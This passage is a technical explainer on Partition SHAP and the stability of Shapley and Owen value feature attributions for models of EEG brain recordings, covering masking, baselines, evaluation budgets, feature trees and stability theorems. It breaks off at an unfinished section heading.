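# Partition SHAP on brain recordings: when Shapley-based feature importance is stable enough to interpret a learned model

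## Shapley values, brain recordings and the meanings of stability

Partition SHAP explains one prediction of a trained machine-learning model. It replaces the inputs group by group with stand-in values, records how the output changes, and gives each input or group a number, called an attribution, for its contribution to that output. The method is part of the SHAP software library, which builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit. Partition SHAP passes the credit down a tree of input groups, and game theorists call the resulting numbers Owen values.

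People read attributions as evidence of what a model relies on. A model relies on an input if changing that input changes its output. Knowing what a model relies on matters when it can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. A seizure detector might respond to signals from a patient's jaw muscles instead of the brain, score well in testing, and later mislead a doctor.

An attribution that changes each time it is computed is poor evidence, so researchers test attributions for stability. Brain recordings make this a hard test because they contain thousands of inputs, most of which resemble their neighbours.

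### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1951. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The company wants to pay each employee a fair part of the profit, but one person's contribution depends on who else is there.

Say the company has two employees, Ana and Ben. It earns nothing with nobody at work, 50 with Ana alone, 40 with Ben alone, and 80 with both, which is less than 90 because their skills overlap. If Ana arrives first, she adds 50 and Ben then adds 30. If Ben arrives first, he adds 40 and Ana then adds 40. Their Shapley values are their average contributions over the two orders, 45 for Ana and 35 for Ben.

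For a set $N$ of $n$ players, the rule takes the same average over all $n!$ orders of arrival. Write $v(S)$ for what a group $S$ earns. Player $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The difference at the end is what $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. With two players, the fraction is 1/2 for either possible $S$, which again gives 45 and 35.

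No other rule has all of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Linearity: if two games run side by side and their profits go into one pot, a player's share of the pot is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.
- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.

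According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Shapley himself listed only three axioms. His efficiency axiom also covers the null player, because it requires any set of players who alone determine every payoff to share the whole amount among themselves.

### From a prediction to a game

A trained model is not yet a game. The formula needs a payoff for every group of players, and a seizure detector accepts only a complete recording, so nobody can run it on half of its inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, bridged the gap by treating inputs as players and imitating their absence. This is masking. The inputs in $S$ keep their real values, stand-in values replace all the others, and the model's output on the patched-together input serves as $v(S)$. The stand-in values are the baseline. With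 a single baseline recording $b$ and a model $f$,

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}),$$

where $x$ is the input under explanation and $\bar S$ contains every input outside $S$.

Suppose a detector reads only two channels and gives one recording a seizure probability of 0.90. The probability is 0.10 with both channels masked, 0.60 with only channel A kept, and 0.50 with only channel B kept. These are Ana's and Ben's numbers divided by 100, plus 0.10. Channel A gets an attribution of 0.45 and channel B gets 0.35, which add up to 0.90 with the starting value of 0.10.

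Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only additive method with three properties: its attributions sum to the prediction, absent inputs get zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. The proof assumes that someone has already chosen how masking works. Chen and colleagues warn that the axioms hold for the game that masking creates and may not hold for the model in the same sense.

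In the SHAP library, a component called the masker implements this decision. According to the SHAP documentation, the masker takes one input and a list of which parts to hide, and returns one or more versions with those parts filled in. The library runs the model on every version and averages the outputs. A user can write a custom masker or supply a table of background recordings to provide the stand-in values.

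A small example in Chen and colleagues' paper shows how much attributions depend on the baseline. The example is a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs. With zeros as the baseline, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 under one numerical coding of gender and −10 under the opposite coding, although the two versions of the model give him the same output. Using averages as the baseline removes the discrepancy. An input that equals a fixed baseline also gets no attribution, since swapping a value for itself changes nothing. Brain signals swing around zero, so with a zero baseline, a stretch of recording that lies flat at zero gets no attribution, even if flatness is exactly what the model detected.

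Most users therefore average over many stand-ins, which they can draw in two ways. Marginal attribution replaces the masked inputs with values from other recordings, regardless of whether those values fit the remaining inputs. The resulting combination may never occur in nature, a drawback that *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes in its comparison of masking methods. Conditional attribution replaces the masked inputs with values that are likely given the remaining inputs, so a masked electrode receives a signal compatible with the electrode beside it. This requires estimating which values are likely, which is much harder than copying values from a table. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but, to make it computable, assumed that inputs are independent, which turns it into the marginal kind. Researchers still dispute which method suits which question. The two would give the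 same result if inputs were independent, but they can differ for brain recordings, whose inputs are far from independent.

### What a model of brain recordings receives

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is easy to record, needs no surgery and tracks changes within milliseconds, but the signal is noisy. *Interpretable and Robust AI in EEG Systems* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists muscle movements, blinks, heartbeats and nearby electrical devices among the contaminants, and adds that the same stimulus evokes different responses in different people.

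A model usually receives EEG in short windows. *CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database* (Guttag, 2010) describes a widely used public collection of recordings from 22 young patients with epilepsy at Children's Hospital Boston. Most of its files contain 23 signals, or channels, sampled 256 times per second. In *Evaluation of the Relation between Ictal EEG Features and XAI Explanations*, Sánchez-Hernández, Torres-Ramos and colleagues (2024) cut this and two other collections into two-second windows and trained a neural network to tell seizure from non-seizure. At 256 samples per second, a two-second window with 23 channels is a table of 23 rows and 512 columns, or 11,776 numbers, each the voltage on one channel at one instant.

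If every input number is a player, the Shapley formula for one of them sums over all groups of the other 11,775. There are $2^{11775}$ such groups, a number with 3,545 digits. Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues used Partition SHAP and set it to mask each channel as one block and give the block a single attribution. *A multi-dimensional CNN-Bi-GRU for IoT-based brain–computer interface in early epileptic seizure detection* instead estimates thousands of attributions for separate time points, then combines them into one number per channel. Both methods produce a bar chart of channels, but the charts may differ because the Shapley value of a block treated as a single player generally differs from the sum of its members' values as separate players.

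Channels resemble one another largely for physical reasons. Currents from the brain spread through fluid, skull and skin before they reach an electrode, which is called volume conduction. Burle, Spieser and colleagues (2015) explain in *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG* that each electrode therefore records a weighted sum of many sources, and that scalp EEG can separate sources only at a scale of about 5 to 9 centimetres. Srinivasan, Nunez and Silberstein modelled the head as four concentric spheres and calculated that electrodes within 10 to 12 centimetres of each other can appear correlated even when the underlying sources are not.

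The mixing distorts the timing of brain activity as well as its location. Burle and colleagues simulated two sources 6 centimetres apart that peaked 150 milliseconds apart. The electrodes above them peaked only 73 milliseconds apart, and the scalp map showed one broad patch of activity instead of two. Applying the surface Laplacian, a mathematical sharpening step, brought the gap back to 144 milliseconds. So even a perfect explanation of a model that uses raw scalp voltages would assign importance to the times when the electrodes peaked, which are not quite when the sources in the brain peaked.

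The wiring of the electrodes also makes channels resemble one another. A voltage is always a difference between two points, and many recordings measure every electrode against one common reference. Electrical activity at the reference then enters every channel. *The Effect of Common Signals on Power, Coherence and Granger Causality* distinguishes this from volume conduction, which mostly affects electrodes close together. Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues instead defined each channel as the difference between two neighbouring electrodes in a chain from front to back. This cancels the common reference, but consecutive channels then share an electrode, with a plus sign in one and a minus sign in the other.

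*Individual finger movement decoding using a novel ultra-high-density electroencephalography-based brain-computer interface system* provides actual sizes, measured in five people who wore very dense electrode grids. The last column is the share of one electrode's variance that its neighbour accounts for.

| Median distance between neighbours | Median correlation | Median shared variance |
|---|---|---|
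| 35.4 mm | 0.43 | 18% |
| 23.6 mm | 0.57 | 32% |
| 8.6 mm | 0.66 | 44% |

The researchers had first subtracted the average of all electrodes from each one. Because the grid covered only one region of the head, this probably removed much of what neighbouring electrodes had in common, so the raw correlations would be higher. Even so, the table is a reason not to treat adjacent electrodes as copies, because electrodes less than a centimetre apart share less than half of their variance.

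Successive samples are much closer to being copies of each other. EEG is strongest at low frequencies and weakens steadily as frequency rises, though the example recording in *Spectral-power associations reflect amplitude modulation and within-frequency interactions on the sub-second timescale* has bumps near 10, 20 and 30 cycles per second. Noise with no correlation between samples would have a flat spectrum. *Analysis of brain connectivity during nitrous oxide sedation using graph theory* points out that a falling spectrum indicates that each value depends on the ones before it. In a pure rhythm of 10 cycles per second, sampled 256 times per second, one cycle spans about 26 samples and adjacent samples correlate at 0.97. Samples half a cycle apart correlate at close to −1, so correlation does not simply fade with distance in time, and a feature tree that groups only adjacent samples misses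 part of the structure.

This matters for masking because setting one sample at the crest of a smooth wave to zero gives the model a narrow notch that no brain produces. The samples on either side also still carry nearly all the information in the missing one.

### Four kinds of stability

"Stable" has several meanings in this literature, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Repeat-run stability is the agreement between explanations when an explainer is run repeatedly on the same model and input with the same settings. A neurologist might request an explanation of the same two-second window twice, with the software drawing 100 background recordings at random each time. If the left temporal channels rank highest in the first explanation and the frontal channels in the second, repeat-run stability is low, even though nothing about the patient or the detector has changed.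 *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lending in which a model rejects a loan applicant with high confidence. One run ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the next ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest. An explainer that makes no random choices passes this test automatically, so we sometimes learn very little from a pass.

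Setting stability is how well explanations agree when the user changes the feature tree, the baseline or the evaluation budget. The evaluation budget is the number of times the explainer may run the model for one explanation. For the neurologist's window, the analyst could replace the zero baseline with an average of the patient's seizure-free EEG, or build the tree from brain regions instead of moments in time, and check whether the same channels still rank highest.

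Equally accurate models trained on the same task can also yield different explanations. Model stability is the agreement between those explanations. If the seizure detector is retrained from different random starting weights, it may reach the same accuracy but rely more on other channels. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends training several models while varying one source of randomness at a time, and examining each model's explanation separately, because an average can hide disagreement between them.

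Data stability is agreement across folds (the different splits of the data into training and test parts), sessions or people. *SHAP analysis of an improved EEG-based mental workload classification framework* tests this on a network that classifies how hard a person is working mentally. The researchers took ten samples per workload class from every subject and session and averaged the SHAP values by channel. They judged the standard deviations small and inferred that the model relies on a similar set of channels throughout. Their numbers support this only weakly. The top channel, O1 at the back of the head, has a mean SHAP value of 0.000135, and the tenth, PO4, has a mean of 0.000098. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation of any of the ten channels, and for P7, in third place, the standard deviation exceeds the mean. The posterior channels as a group may matter in most sessions,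 but the order within the top ten could easily change with other people.

The example also shows that whether attributions count as stable depends on the measure used. O1 and P6 tie for first place, so a tiny change in the numbers can swap them. Hwang and colleagues found the same problem in their tests. The usual distance between two lists of attributions can be small even when the top-ranked features change, and those are the features most people look at.

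Disagreement between attributions is clearly due to the explainer only in repeat runs. Two detectors that learned different patterns should get different attributions, and so should two patients whose seizures begin in different parts of the brain. Changing the baseline changes the cooperative game, and therefore the correct Shapley values. High agreement across baselines is reassuring, but low agreement may only mean that the analyst has asked two different questions.

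### From a stable number to a claim

A stable attribution can still be wrong. A program that output "channel O1" for every recording would be perfectly stable in all four senses. Hwang and colleagues found a subtler example when they summarised SHAP's background data by a few cluster centres (the K-Means option) instead of drawing rows at random. In their experiments this reduced the variation between runs, but the resulting explanations could be far from those computed with the full training data as background, because SHAP was then estimating a slightly different quantity.

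So checking whether an attribution is correct means checking both that the software's estimate is close to the Shapley or Owen value of the game that the masker defines, and that this value tracks the model's reliance on its features. More computing time improves the estimate but doesn't affect whether the exact value tracks reliance.

That link also matters outside neuroscience. Hwang and colleagues write that institutions in lending, healthcare and public services use explanations to justify decisions to the people affected, guide human reviewers and show legal compliance. The SHAP library also includes a masker for text, so anyone can apply the same procedure to a language model and see which words "mattered" for an answer. In each case, people treat an attribution as evidence of what a model relies on, and they seldom have an independent way to check it.

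An argument based on brain recordings can also fail when it moves from the model to the brain. Even if a detector relies on the left temporal channels, concluding that the patients' seizures arise in the left temporal lobe requires evidence that no explanation of the model contains. Some researchers keep these two claims separate. *Conditional spatial classification of expert-confirmed interictal epileptiform discharge epochs* studies the abnormal bursts that occur between seizures. Its classifier received two heart-signal channels along with the EEG, and these accounted for 30.9% of all SHAP attribution. The paper concludes that the classifier used the heart signals, but it does not call them a marker of epilepsy, because a heart signal can also reveal who the patient is or whether the patient is asleep. *XGBoost Classification of Epileptic EEG Using Nonlinear Dynamical Features and SHAP*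 likewise reports that its model's seizure predictions go with low signal complexity, and presents this as a fact about how the fitted model used its inputs, without suggesting that low complexity causes seizures.

Other work does not separate the two kinds of claim. Zhou and colleagues define interpretability for EEG systems as conformity of a model's inner workings to physiological principles, so a model of imagined movement, for example, should draw on electrodes around the motor cortex. This is a sensible standard for models but a misleading test of explanations. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that such a model may respond to noise from involuntary muscle movements, and an accurate explanation of a model that does so has to look physiologically wrong. An analyst who trusts only plausible maps would discard the one that exposed the fault.

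Even a correct claim about a channel does not identify a location in the brain. A detector that relies on O1 is using a mixture of all the signals from within several centimetres of O1 and whatever the reference electrode contributed.

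## How Partition SHAP divides credit under a limited budget

Partition SHAP leaves out nearly all of the $2^{11775}$ groups in the full Shapley sum. It uses only groups that fit a feature tree, a hierarchy that splits the inputs into ever smaller blocks. Evaluating all of those groups is still too much work for a recording with thousands of inputs, so the software stops when it reaches its evaluation budget and divides the remaining credit equally. The resulting importance scores therefore depend on the tree and the stopping point as well as on the model.

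### The Owen recursion

In 1977 Guillermo Owen proposed a rule for players who come in groups. Like the Shapley value, it averages contributions over orders of arrival, but it counts only the orders in which members of a group arrive one right after another. If Ana and Ben share a car and a third employee, Carla, takes the train, Carla can't arrive between them, which leaves four of the six possible orders.

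Partition SHAP applies this rule to the largest blocks, then to the blocks inside them, and so on down to single inputs. The SHAP documentation and most papers call the results Owen values, but game theorists call such nested values Winter values, as Fulop (2024) notes in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. SHAP's own *Simple California Demo 2.0* notebook labels the output "Binary Winter values".

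"Binary" refers to the tree, in which every block splits into exactly two. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, a paper on explaining image classifiers, give a short formula for this case, which they derived themselves because they had not found it in print. Let $T$ be a block with halves $T_1$ and $T_2$, let input $i$ belong to $T_1$, and let $Q$ be the inputs outside $T$ that currently keep their real values. Then

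$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)&\text{if }T\text{ splits into }T_1\text{ and }T_2,\\[6pt]\dfrac{v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)}{|T|}&\text{if }T\text{ is indivisible.}\end{cases}$$

The attribution of $i$ is this quantity for the whole input, starting with $Q$ empty. The first line evaluates the half that contains $i$ twice, once with the other half present and once with it absent, and averages the results. The second line applies at the bottom of the tree, where it divides what an indivisible block adds to the output equally among the block's members.

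The two-channel detector described earlier needs only one split, which gives the Shapley values. Partition SHAP can differ from the Shapley values only when there are at least three inputs. For an input $d$ splits below the top, $d$ blocks split off along its path, and each is either wholly present or wholly absent. The input's credit is the average of its effects across the $2^d$ combinations of these blocks.

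### What the software does at each split

In an older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*, the source file for the method, this recursion starts at the top of the tree. The code first runs the model on a fully masked input and on the complete input. The difference between the two outputs is the credit to divide, and at first all of it belongs to the top block.

To split a block, the code creates two new masks. One adds the left half to whatever is already present, and the other adds the right half. Write $f_{00}$ for the output with neither half, $f_{10}$ with only the left, $f_{01}$ with only the right and $f_{11}$ with both. The code already knows $f_{00}$ and $f_{11}$, so two new evaluations provide four effects:

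| | Other half absent | Other half present |
|---|---|---|
| Left half | $f_{10}-f_{00}$ | $f_{11}-f_{01}$ |
| Right half | $f_{01}-f_{00}$ | $f_{11}-f_{10}$ |

Each effect gets half the weight of the block it came from and enters a queue as a separate item. An item is a block in one particular context, so the code may split the same block in one context and leave it whole in another. The code next splits the item with the largest product of absolute effect and weight.

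Rashid and colleagues describe the order differently. In their main text, the method splits the block with the largest summed attribution, while in their pseudo-code it chooses by weight alone. The difference matters when the budget is small, because all items on one level of a balanced tree have the same weight. Choosing by weight would therefore finish each level before starting the next, regardless of which parts of the input affect the model's output. SHAP's rule splits further wherever it has already found a large effect.

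The code also takes items from the queue in batches so that the model can process several masks together. A large batch includes weaker items before the model has evaluated the strongest one. Batch size therefore affects speed, but it can also change the attributions whenever the budget runs out before the whole tree has been evaluated.

When the budget runs out, the credit for every item still in the queue stays on that item's block. A final routine then passes this credit down the tree in proportion to the number of inputs on each side, so every input in the block gets an equal share. If a block of 736 voltages has 0.20 of credit left on it, each voltage gets about 0.00027, even if a single voltage produced the whole effect.

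The SHAP documentation notebook *Partition explainer* warns that the algorithm "will often leave credit on internal nodes". According to the notebook, this is acceptable for text and images, where neighbouring pieces belong together, but undesirable for tables, for which the library chooses other explainers by default. An EEG window resembles text and images in that successive samples on one channel form a natural group, but it resembles a table in that two channels from opposite sides of the head do not.

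The final attributions do not distinguish measured effects from equal shares. An input's attribution may combine its own effects in some contexts with a share of a larger block's effect in others. However, the code stores the credit from before it was shared in an array called `dvalues`, so an analyst can work out how much of the total came from blocks that the software never finished splitting.

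The default budget in the older copy is 500 evaluations, including the two opening ones. SHAP's current documentation allows either a whole number or "auto" and gives no figure for "auto". SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list no change from version 0.44 (December 2023) to version 0.52 (May 2026) in the default or the equal sharing, so 500 is probably still right. Researchers can avoid the doubt by setting the budget themselves. The budget counts masks, so with 100 background recordings, 500 evaluations can mean 50,000 model runs.

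### The cost of finishing the tree

Each split uses two evaluations and leaves four items, each with one level fewer to go. The number of evaluations needed to finish a balanced tree with $d$ levels is therefore

$$a(d)=4\,a(d-1)+2,\qquad a(0)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a(d)=\frac{2\,(4^d-1)}{3}.$$

The recurrence comes from Rashid and colleagues. Their printed solution has $d-1$ in the exponent, which must be a slip, since it would mean the first split needs no model evaluations.

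| Blocks | Levels | Evaluations to finish a balanced tree | Masks for the full Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 170 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 5 | 682 | 4.3 billion |
| 64 | 6 | 2,730 | 18 quintillion |

SHAP's *Exact explainer* describes the amount of computation on a balanced tree as quadratic in the number of inputs, and Rashid and colleagues describe it as exponential in the depth. These descriptions are equivalent because a balanced tree with $d$ levels has $M=2^d$ blocks at the bottom, so $4^d=M^2$. Doubling the number of blocks adds one level and requires about four times as much computation.

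The default budget leaves 498 evaluations after the first two. Spread evenly, they complete a tree that divides the window of 11,776 voltages into 16 blocks of 736, and they cover 164 of the 256 further splits needed to complete 32 blocks. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 evaluations for images and also shows a run with 5,000 for finer detail. Ten times the default budget completes only four times as many blocks. The notebook's recommendation is based on how detailed the picture looks, and the notebook doesn't test whether the values are accurate.

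For single voltages, the formula gives roughly 92 million evaluations. A tree that halves the 11,776 inputs as evenly as possible needs more, about 103 million, because 11,776 is not a power of two. At a thousand evaluations per second, explaining one two-second window would take more than a day.

The tree determines what the 16 blocks contain. According to Rashid and colleagues, SHAP's standard tree for images cuts each rectangle in half across its longer side. If an analyst gave it an EEG window as an image with 23 rows for channels and 512 columns for time samples, the first five levels of cuts would divide only time, because the slices have more columns than rows until they are 16 samples wide. Only the sixth level would separate any channels. With the default budget spread evenly, every channel would therefore receive the same total. SHAP's priority rule prevents this by going deeper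 in some slices, but the differences between channels would then come from those slices alone.

Dividing credit among fewer, larger blocks requires far fewer evaluations. If each of 23 channels is one indivisible block, a tree that halves them as evenly as possible needs 396 evaluations, including the first two, which is within the default budget. The result is then the exact Owen value for the chosen baseline. Masking whole channels, as Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues did, therefore reduces computation as well as making the chart easier to read. Fulop explains how to keep a block indivisible inside a larger tree. The code stops descending wherever the tree's description contains a negative distance. SHAP's Exact explainer can use the same trees and never leaves credit on a block. In an older copy of SHAP, its default budget is 100,000 evaluations, enough for a balanced tree with 256 blocks.

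These figures assume a balanced tree. If a tree instead separates one channel from the other 22, then one from the remaining 21, and so on, evaluating it fully takes $2^{23}$ masks, about 8.4 million, which is every possible combination of channels. Clustering algorithms can produce trees with long one-sided branches like this, so whether the number of masks grows quadratically with the number of inputs depends on the tree's shape.

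A larger budget brings the attributions closer to the Owen values but not, in general, to the Shapley values. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which uses the same game theory to explain why financial forecasts change, attributes the smaller number of masks needed for Owen values to a change in the allocation rule. Under its bound for a single layer of groups, sixteen channels in four regions of four need at most 464 different masks, compared with 65,536 for the Shapley value. A balanced binary tree over the same channels needs 172. According to the SHAP notebook, the Exact, Permutation and Partition explainers agree when the budget is unlimited, which applies when they share a tree.

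### One game under three trees

A detector might output 1 if channel C is present together with A or B, and 0 otherwise. A and B might be neighbouring electrodes with nearly the same signal, so the detector can use either. Whichever channel completes a working combination gets the credit.

| Tree | A | B | C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
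| {A, B}, {C} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {A, C}, {B} | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| {B, C}, {A} | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Without a tree, A completes a combination in only one of the six orders (C, A, B), and B also does so in only one (C, B, A). C completes a combination in the other four.

Putting A and B in one block leaves the orders ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA. C completes the combination in two of them, and A and B each complete it in one. Fulop uses this game to argue in favour of trees. The detector needs C and one of the pair, so giving each side half the credit seems closer to how the model works than the Shapley value's two thirds for C. This preference is reasonable, but it depends on someone having grouped the two interchangeable channels together.

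If the tree pairs A with C instead, the remaining orders are ACB, CAB, BAC and BCA. B always arrives before or after both of the others, so it never completes anything and gets 0, while A gets 1/4. The detector treats A and B identically, but a chart of these values would suggest that it uses A and ignores B. A tree that pairs B with C would give B 1/4 and A 0.

This behavior follows from the definition of Owen values, not from a bug. Owen values satisfy a weaker version of the symmetry property, which guarantees equal treatment only to interchangeable inputs or blocks with the same parent in the tree. A and B share a parent only in the first of the three trees.

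Averaged over the three trees, the credits are 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C, which equal the Shapley values. *The Shapley Value, the Owen Value, and the Veil of Ignorance* (2009) proves for groupings in general that the Shapley value is the expected Owen value when the probability of a grouping does not depend on which player is which. The result also holds for deeper trees, because averaging over every assignment of inputs to positions restores full symmetry and keeps the other three properties. An analyst with no good reason to prefer one tree could therefore average over several random trees, though each would need its own budget.

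The binary format also adds some arbitrariness, because a binary tree has to pair two of three brain regions even if they have no natural pairing. Version 0.48 of SHAP, released in June 2025, added an explainer based on Fulop's work that allows any number of branches. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) had already set out the mathematics for nested groupings. With A, B and C as three branches of one node, the new explainer should return the Shapley values. However, Fulop says his implementation cannot stop early and needs a lot of memory, so it suits trees with few blocks.

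SHAP's `fixed_context` option can value each half only with the other half absent, which reduces the number of evaluations for 16 blocks from 170 to 30. Any effect that requires both halves then stays on the parent block, and all its members share it equally. In the game above, nothing happens until C joins A or B. Under the tree {A, B}, {C}, all the credit therefore stays at the top and each channel gets 1/3, which loses the information that separates C from the other two.

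### Where chance enters

Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP, two other estimators, draw combinations of inputs at random, which Hwang and colleagues identify as one reason two explanations of the same prediction can disagree. In Partition SHAP, the tree and the model's outputs determine which masks are used and in what order. The source code uses a random number only to choose which of two items to split first when their weighted effects are exactly equal. For a given batch size, this choice affects the result only if the budget runs out before the code has split both.

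If the model itself makes no random choices, the baseline is the other possible source of randomness between runs. Drawing new background recordings for each run changes every masked output and possibly the order in which Partition SHAP splits groups of features. Since version 0.52, SHAP logs a message whenever it uses only a sample of the background data, which makes the sampling easier to notice. With zeros as the baseline, repeated runs should agree almost perfectly.

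They can give the same wrong answer. For example, suppose a detector adds up the contributions of four channels. Its output is 0.10 with all four masked. Channel A raises it by 0.30, B lowers it by 0.30, C raises it by 0.20 and D has no effect. The tree pairs A with B and C with D. The budget is 8 evaluations, and the batches are small enough to split one block at a time.

Two evaluations go to the empty and complete inputs and two to the top split. A and B together add nothing, so their block goes to the back of the queue. The remaining four evaluations split the block of C and D in its two contexts, and then the budget is gone. A and B share a credit of zero:

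| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attribution | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After 8 evaluations | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The two most influential channels look irrelevant. The attributions still add up to 0.20, the difference between the complete and the masked output, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem. Repeated runs would give the same four numbers. Twelve evaluations would have been enough to finish the tree.

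SHAP's documentation is correct that Owen values equal Shapley values for linear models, such as this detector. Each input adds the same amount in every order, so restricting the orders doesn't change the result. But this equality is guaranteed only if the calculation finishes, and the software stopped before then.

In a large recording, the same thing could happen to a pair of inputs far down the tree. Recordings made in front-to-back chains are an obvious place to check for this, because consecutive channels share an electrode that has opposite signs in the two channels. One channel could push the output up while its neighbour pushes it down, and a tree built from physical distance would group them.

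### Whether the tree accounts for correlation

The documentation makes a larger claim as well. If the tree groups correlated inputs together, it states, their correlations are "accounted for", in the sense that the group's total credit does not depend on how its members behave when masking breaks the correlation between them. For totals, the claim is right, and the four effects in a split show why. The credits of the two halves add up to

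$$\tfrac12\bigl[(f_{10}-f_{00})+(f_{11}-f_{01})\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[(f_{01}-f_{00})+(f_{11}-f_{10})\bigr]=f_{11}-f_{00}.$$

The outputs $f_{10}$ and $f_{01}$ come from artificial inputs in which one electrode has its real signal and its near-copy has a stand-in. These outputs cancel in the pair's total credit, so the total stays the same even if the model behaves strangely on those inputs. This also holds when the budget runs out just below the block, because equal sharing changes how credit is split within the block but not the sum.

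The outputs with only one electrode of a pair kept cancel out of the pair's total, but they still affect how that total is split. Suppose a detector gives 0.10 with electrodes A and B both masked, 0.50 with both kept, 0.30 with only A and 0.20 with only B. A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.15. If retraining raises the output with only A to 0.70 and changes nothing else, A gets 0.45 and B gets −0.05. The pair's total is 0.40 both times. If A and B always carry nearly the same signal, no real recording would reveal the difference between the two detectors, yet B's attribution suggests that it supports the prediction in the first and counts against it in the second. Reporting the pair's total is therefore much safer than ranking A and B.

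The guarantee also covers only groups that are blocks in the tree. In the three-channel game, A and B together receive 1/2 when they form a block and 1/4 when they do not. So the analyst has to know in advance which inputs belong together, which is difficult for brain recordings. SHAP's tree-building function uses correlation distance by default. This distance is usually defined as one minus the correlation, so it is greatest when the correlation is −1. Two samples half a cycle apart in a steady rhythm would therefore end up far apart in the tree, although each almost determines the other.

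SHAP's *Exact explainer* notebook reports that explanations of tabular data generally differ little with and without a partition tree. In its example, a table of people's incomes, only the features "marital status" and "relationship" share more than half of their explanatory power. This is weak evidence for EEG, where almost every input is strongly correlated with others nearby in both space and time.

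Even a well-chosen tree separates some correlated features. Splitting the scalp into left and right halves puts electrodes on either side of the midline into different blocks, although they pick up many of the same sources. Splitting time instead keeps the electrodes together but cuts through ongoing waves. In both cases the software masks one block while its correlated neighbours keep their real values, so the total credit for those blocks depends on how the model handles the mismatch.

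## What is proved about attributions to correlated features

As the example of the retrained detector showed, two detectors can agree on every real recording and still get different marginal attributions, because masking also runs them on artificial inputs, where training barely constrains their output.

### A detector that never fires

Suppose the readings from electrodes A and B always have the same sign, and each is positive half the time. A detector outputs 1 if A is positive and B is negative, and 0 otherwise. That combination never occurs, so on real recordings this detector behaves exactly like one that always outputs 0.

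When both electrodes are positive in the recording being explained, the output is 0 with both kept. It is also 0 with both masked, because the stand-ins come as a pair from another real recording. With only A kept, half of the stand-ins for B are negative, so the average output is 0.5. With only B kept, the output is 0 whatever A is. Averaging over the two orders of adding the electrodes gives A an attribution of 0.25 and B an attribution of −0.25. For the detector that always outputs 0, both attributions are zero.

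When A is positive, conditional attribution would replace B only with positive values, so the forbidden combination would never arise and both detectors would get attributions of zero.

This example is simplified from *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021), since retitled *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models*. The paper's central question is whether models with similar outputs always have similar attributions.

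### The stability theorems

The answer depends on where one compares the outputs. Let $X$ be a randomly chosen real recording, and measure the distance between models $f$ and $g$ by the root-mean-square difference in their outputs:

$$\|f-g\|=\sqrt{\mathbb E\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]}.$$

For exact conditional Shapley values, Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that

$$\sqrt{\mathbb E\sum_i\bigl(\phi_i(f,X)-\phi_i(g,X)\bigr)^2}\;\le\;\|f-g\|.$$

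So if two models nearly agree on real data, their conditional attributions nearly agree too, however strongly the inputs are correlated.

Attribution is linear, so the difference between the attributions for $f$ and $g$ is the attribution for $h=f-g$. If we reveal the inputs one at a time and update the best guess of $h$ after each, an input's credit in that order is the update it causes. The updates are uncorrelated, because if an earlier one helped predict a later one, the guess in between would not have been the best available. Their variances therefore add up to the variance of $h$, which is at most $\|h\|^2$. Averaging the credits over many orders cannot increase this sum. The same argument covers Owen values, which average over fewer orders.

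The bound applies to the average over recordings, so the attributions for one unusual recording can still change a lot. It also assumes exact conditional values, which nobody has for EEG.

Marginal attributions have a similar bound only if the distance between models also counts mixed inputs, which combine parts of two different recordings. The paper proves that two models can be arbitrarily close on real recordings alone while their marginal attributions stay far apart. The proof needs a pair of features for which some combinations of values are arbitrarily rarer in real recordings than in mixed inputs. For two jointly Gaussian signals, any nonzero correlation is enough. When one electrode takes an extreme value, the other is extremely rarely near zero in real recordings, but in mixed inputs it is near zero as often as usual.

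This theorem covers every conceivable model. Miroshnikov and colleagues acknowledge that training reaches only a small part of the space of models, which makes the instability hard to demonstrate numerically. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of stability, but experiments are needed to measure how much two retrained detectors differ.

### Two good models of the same signal

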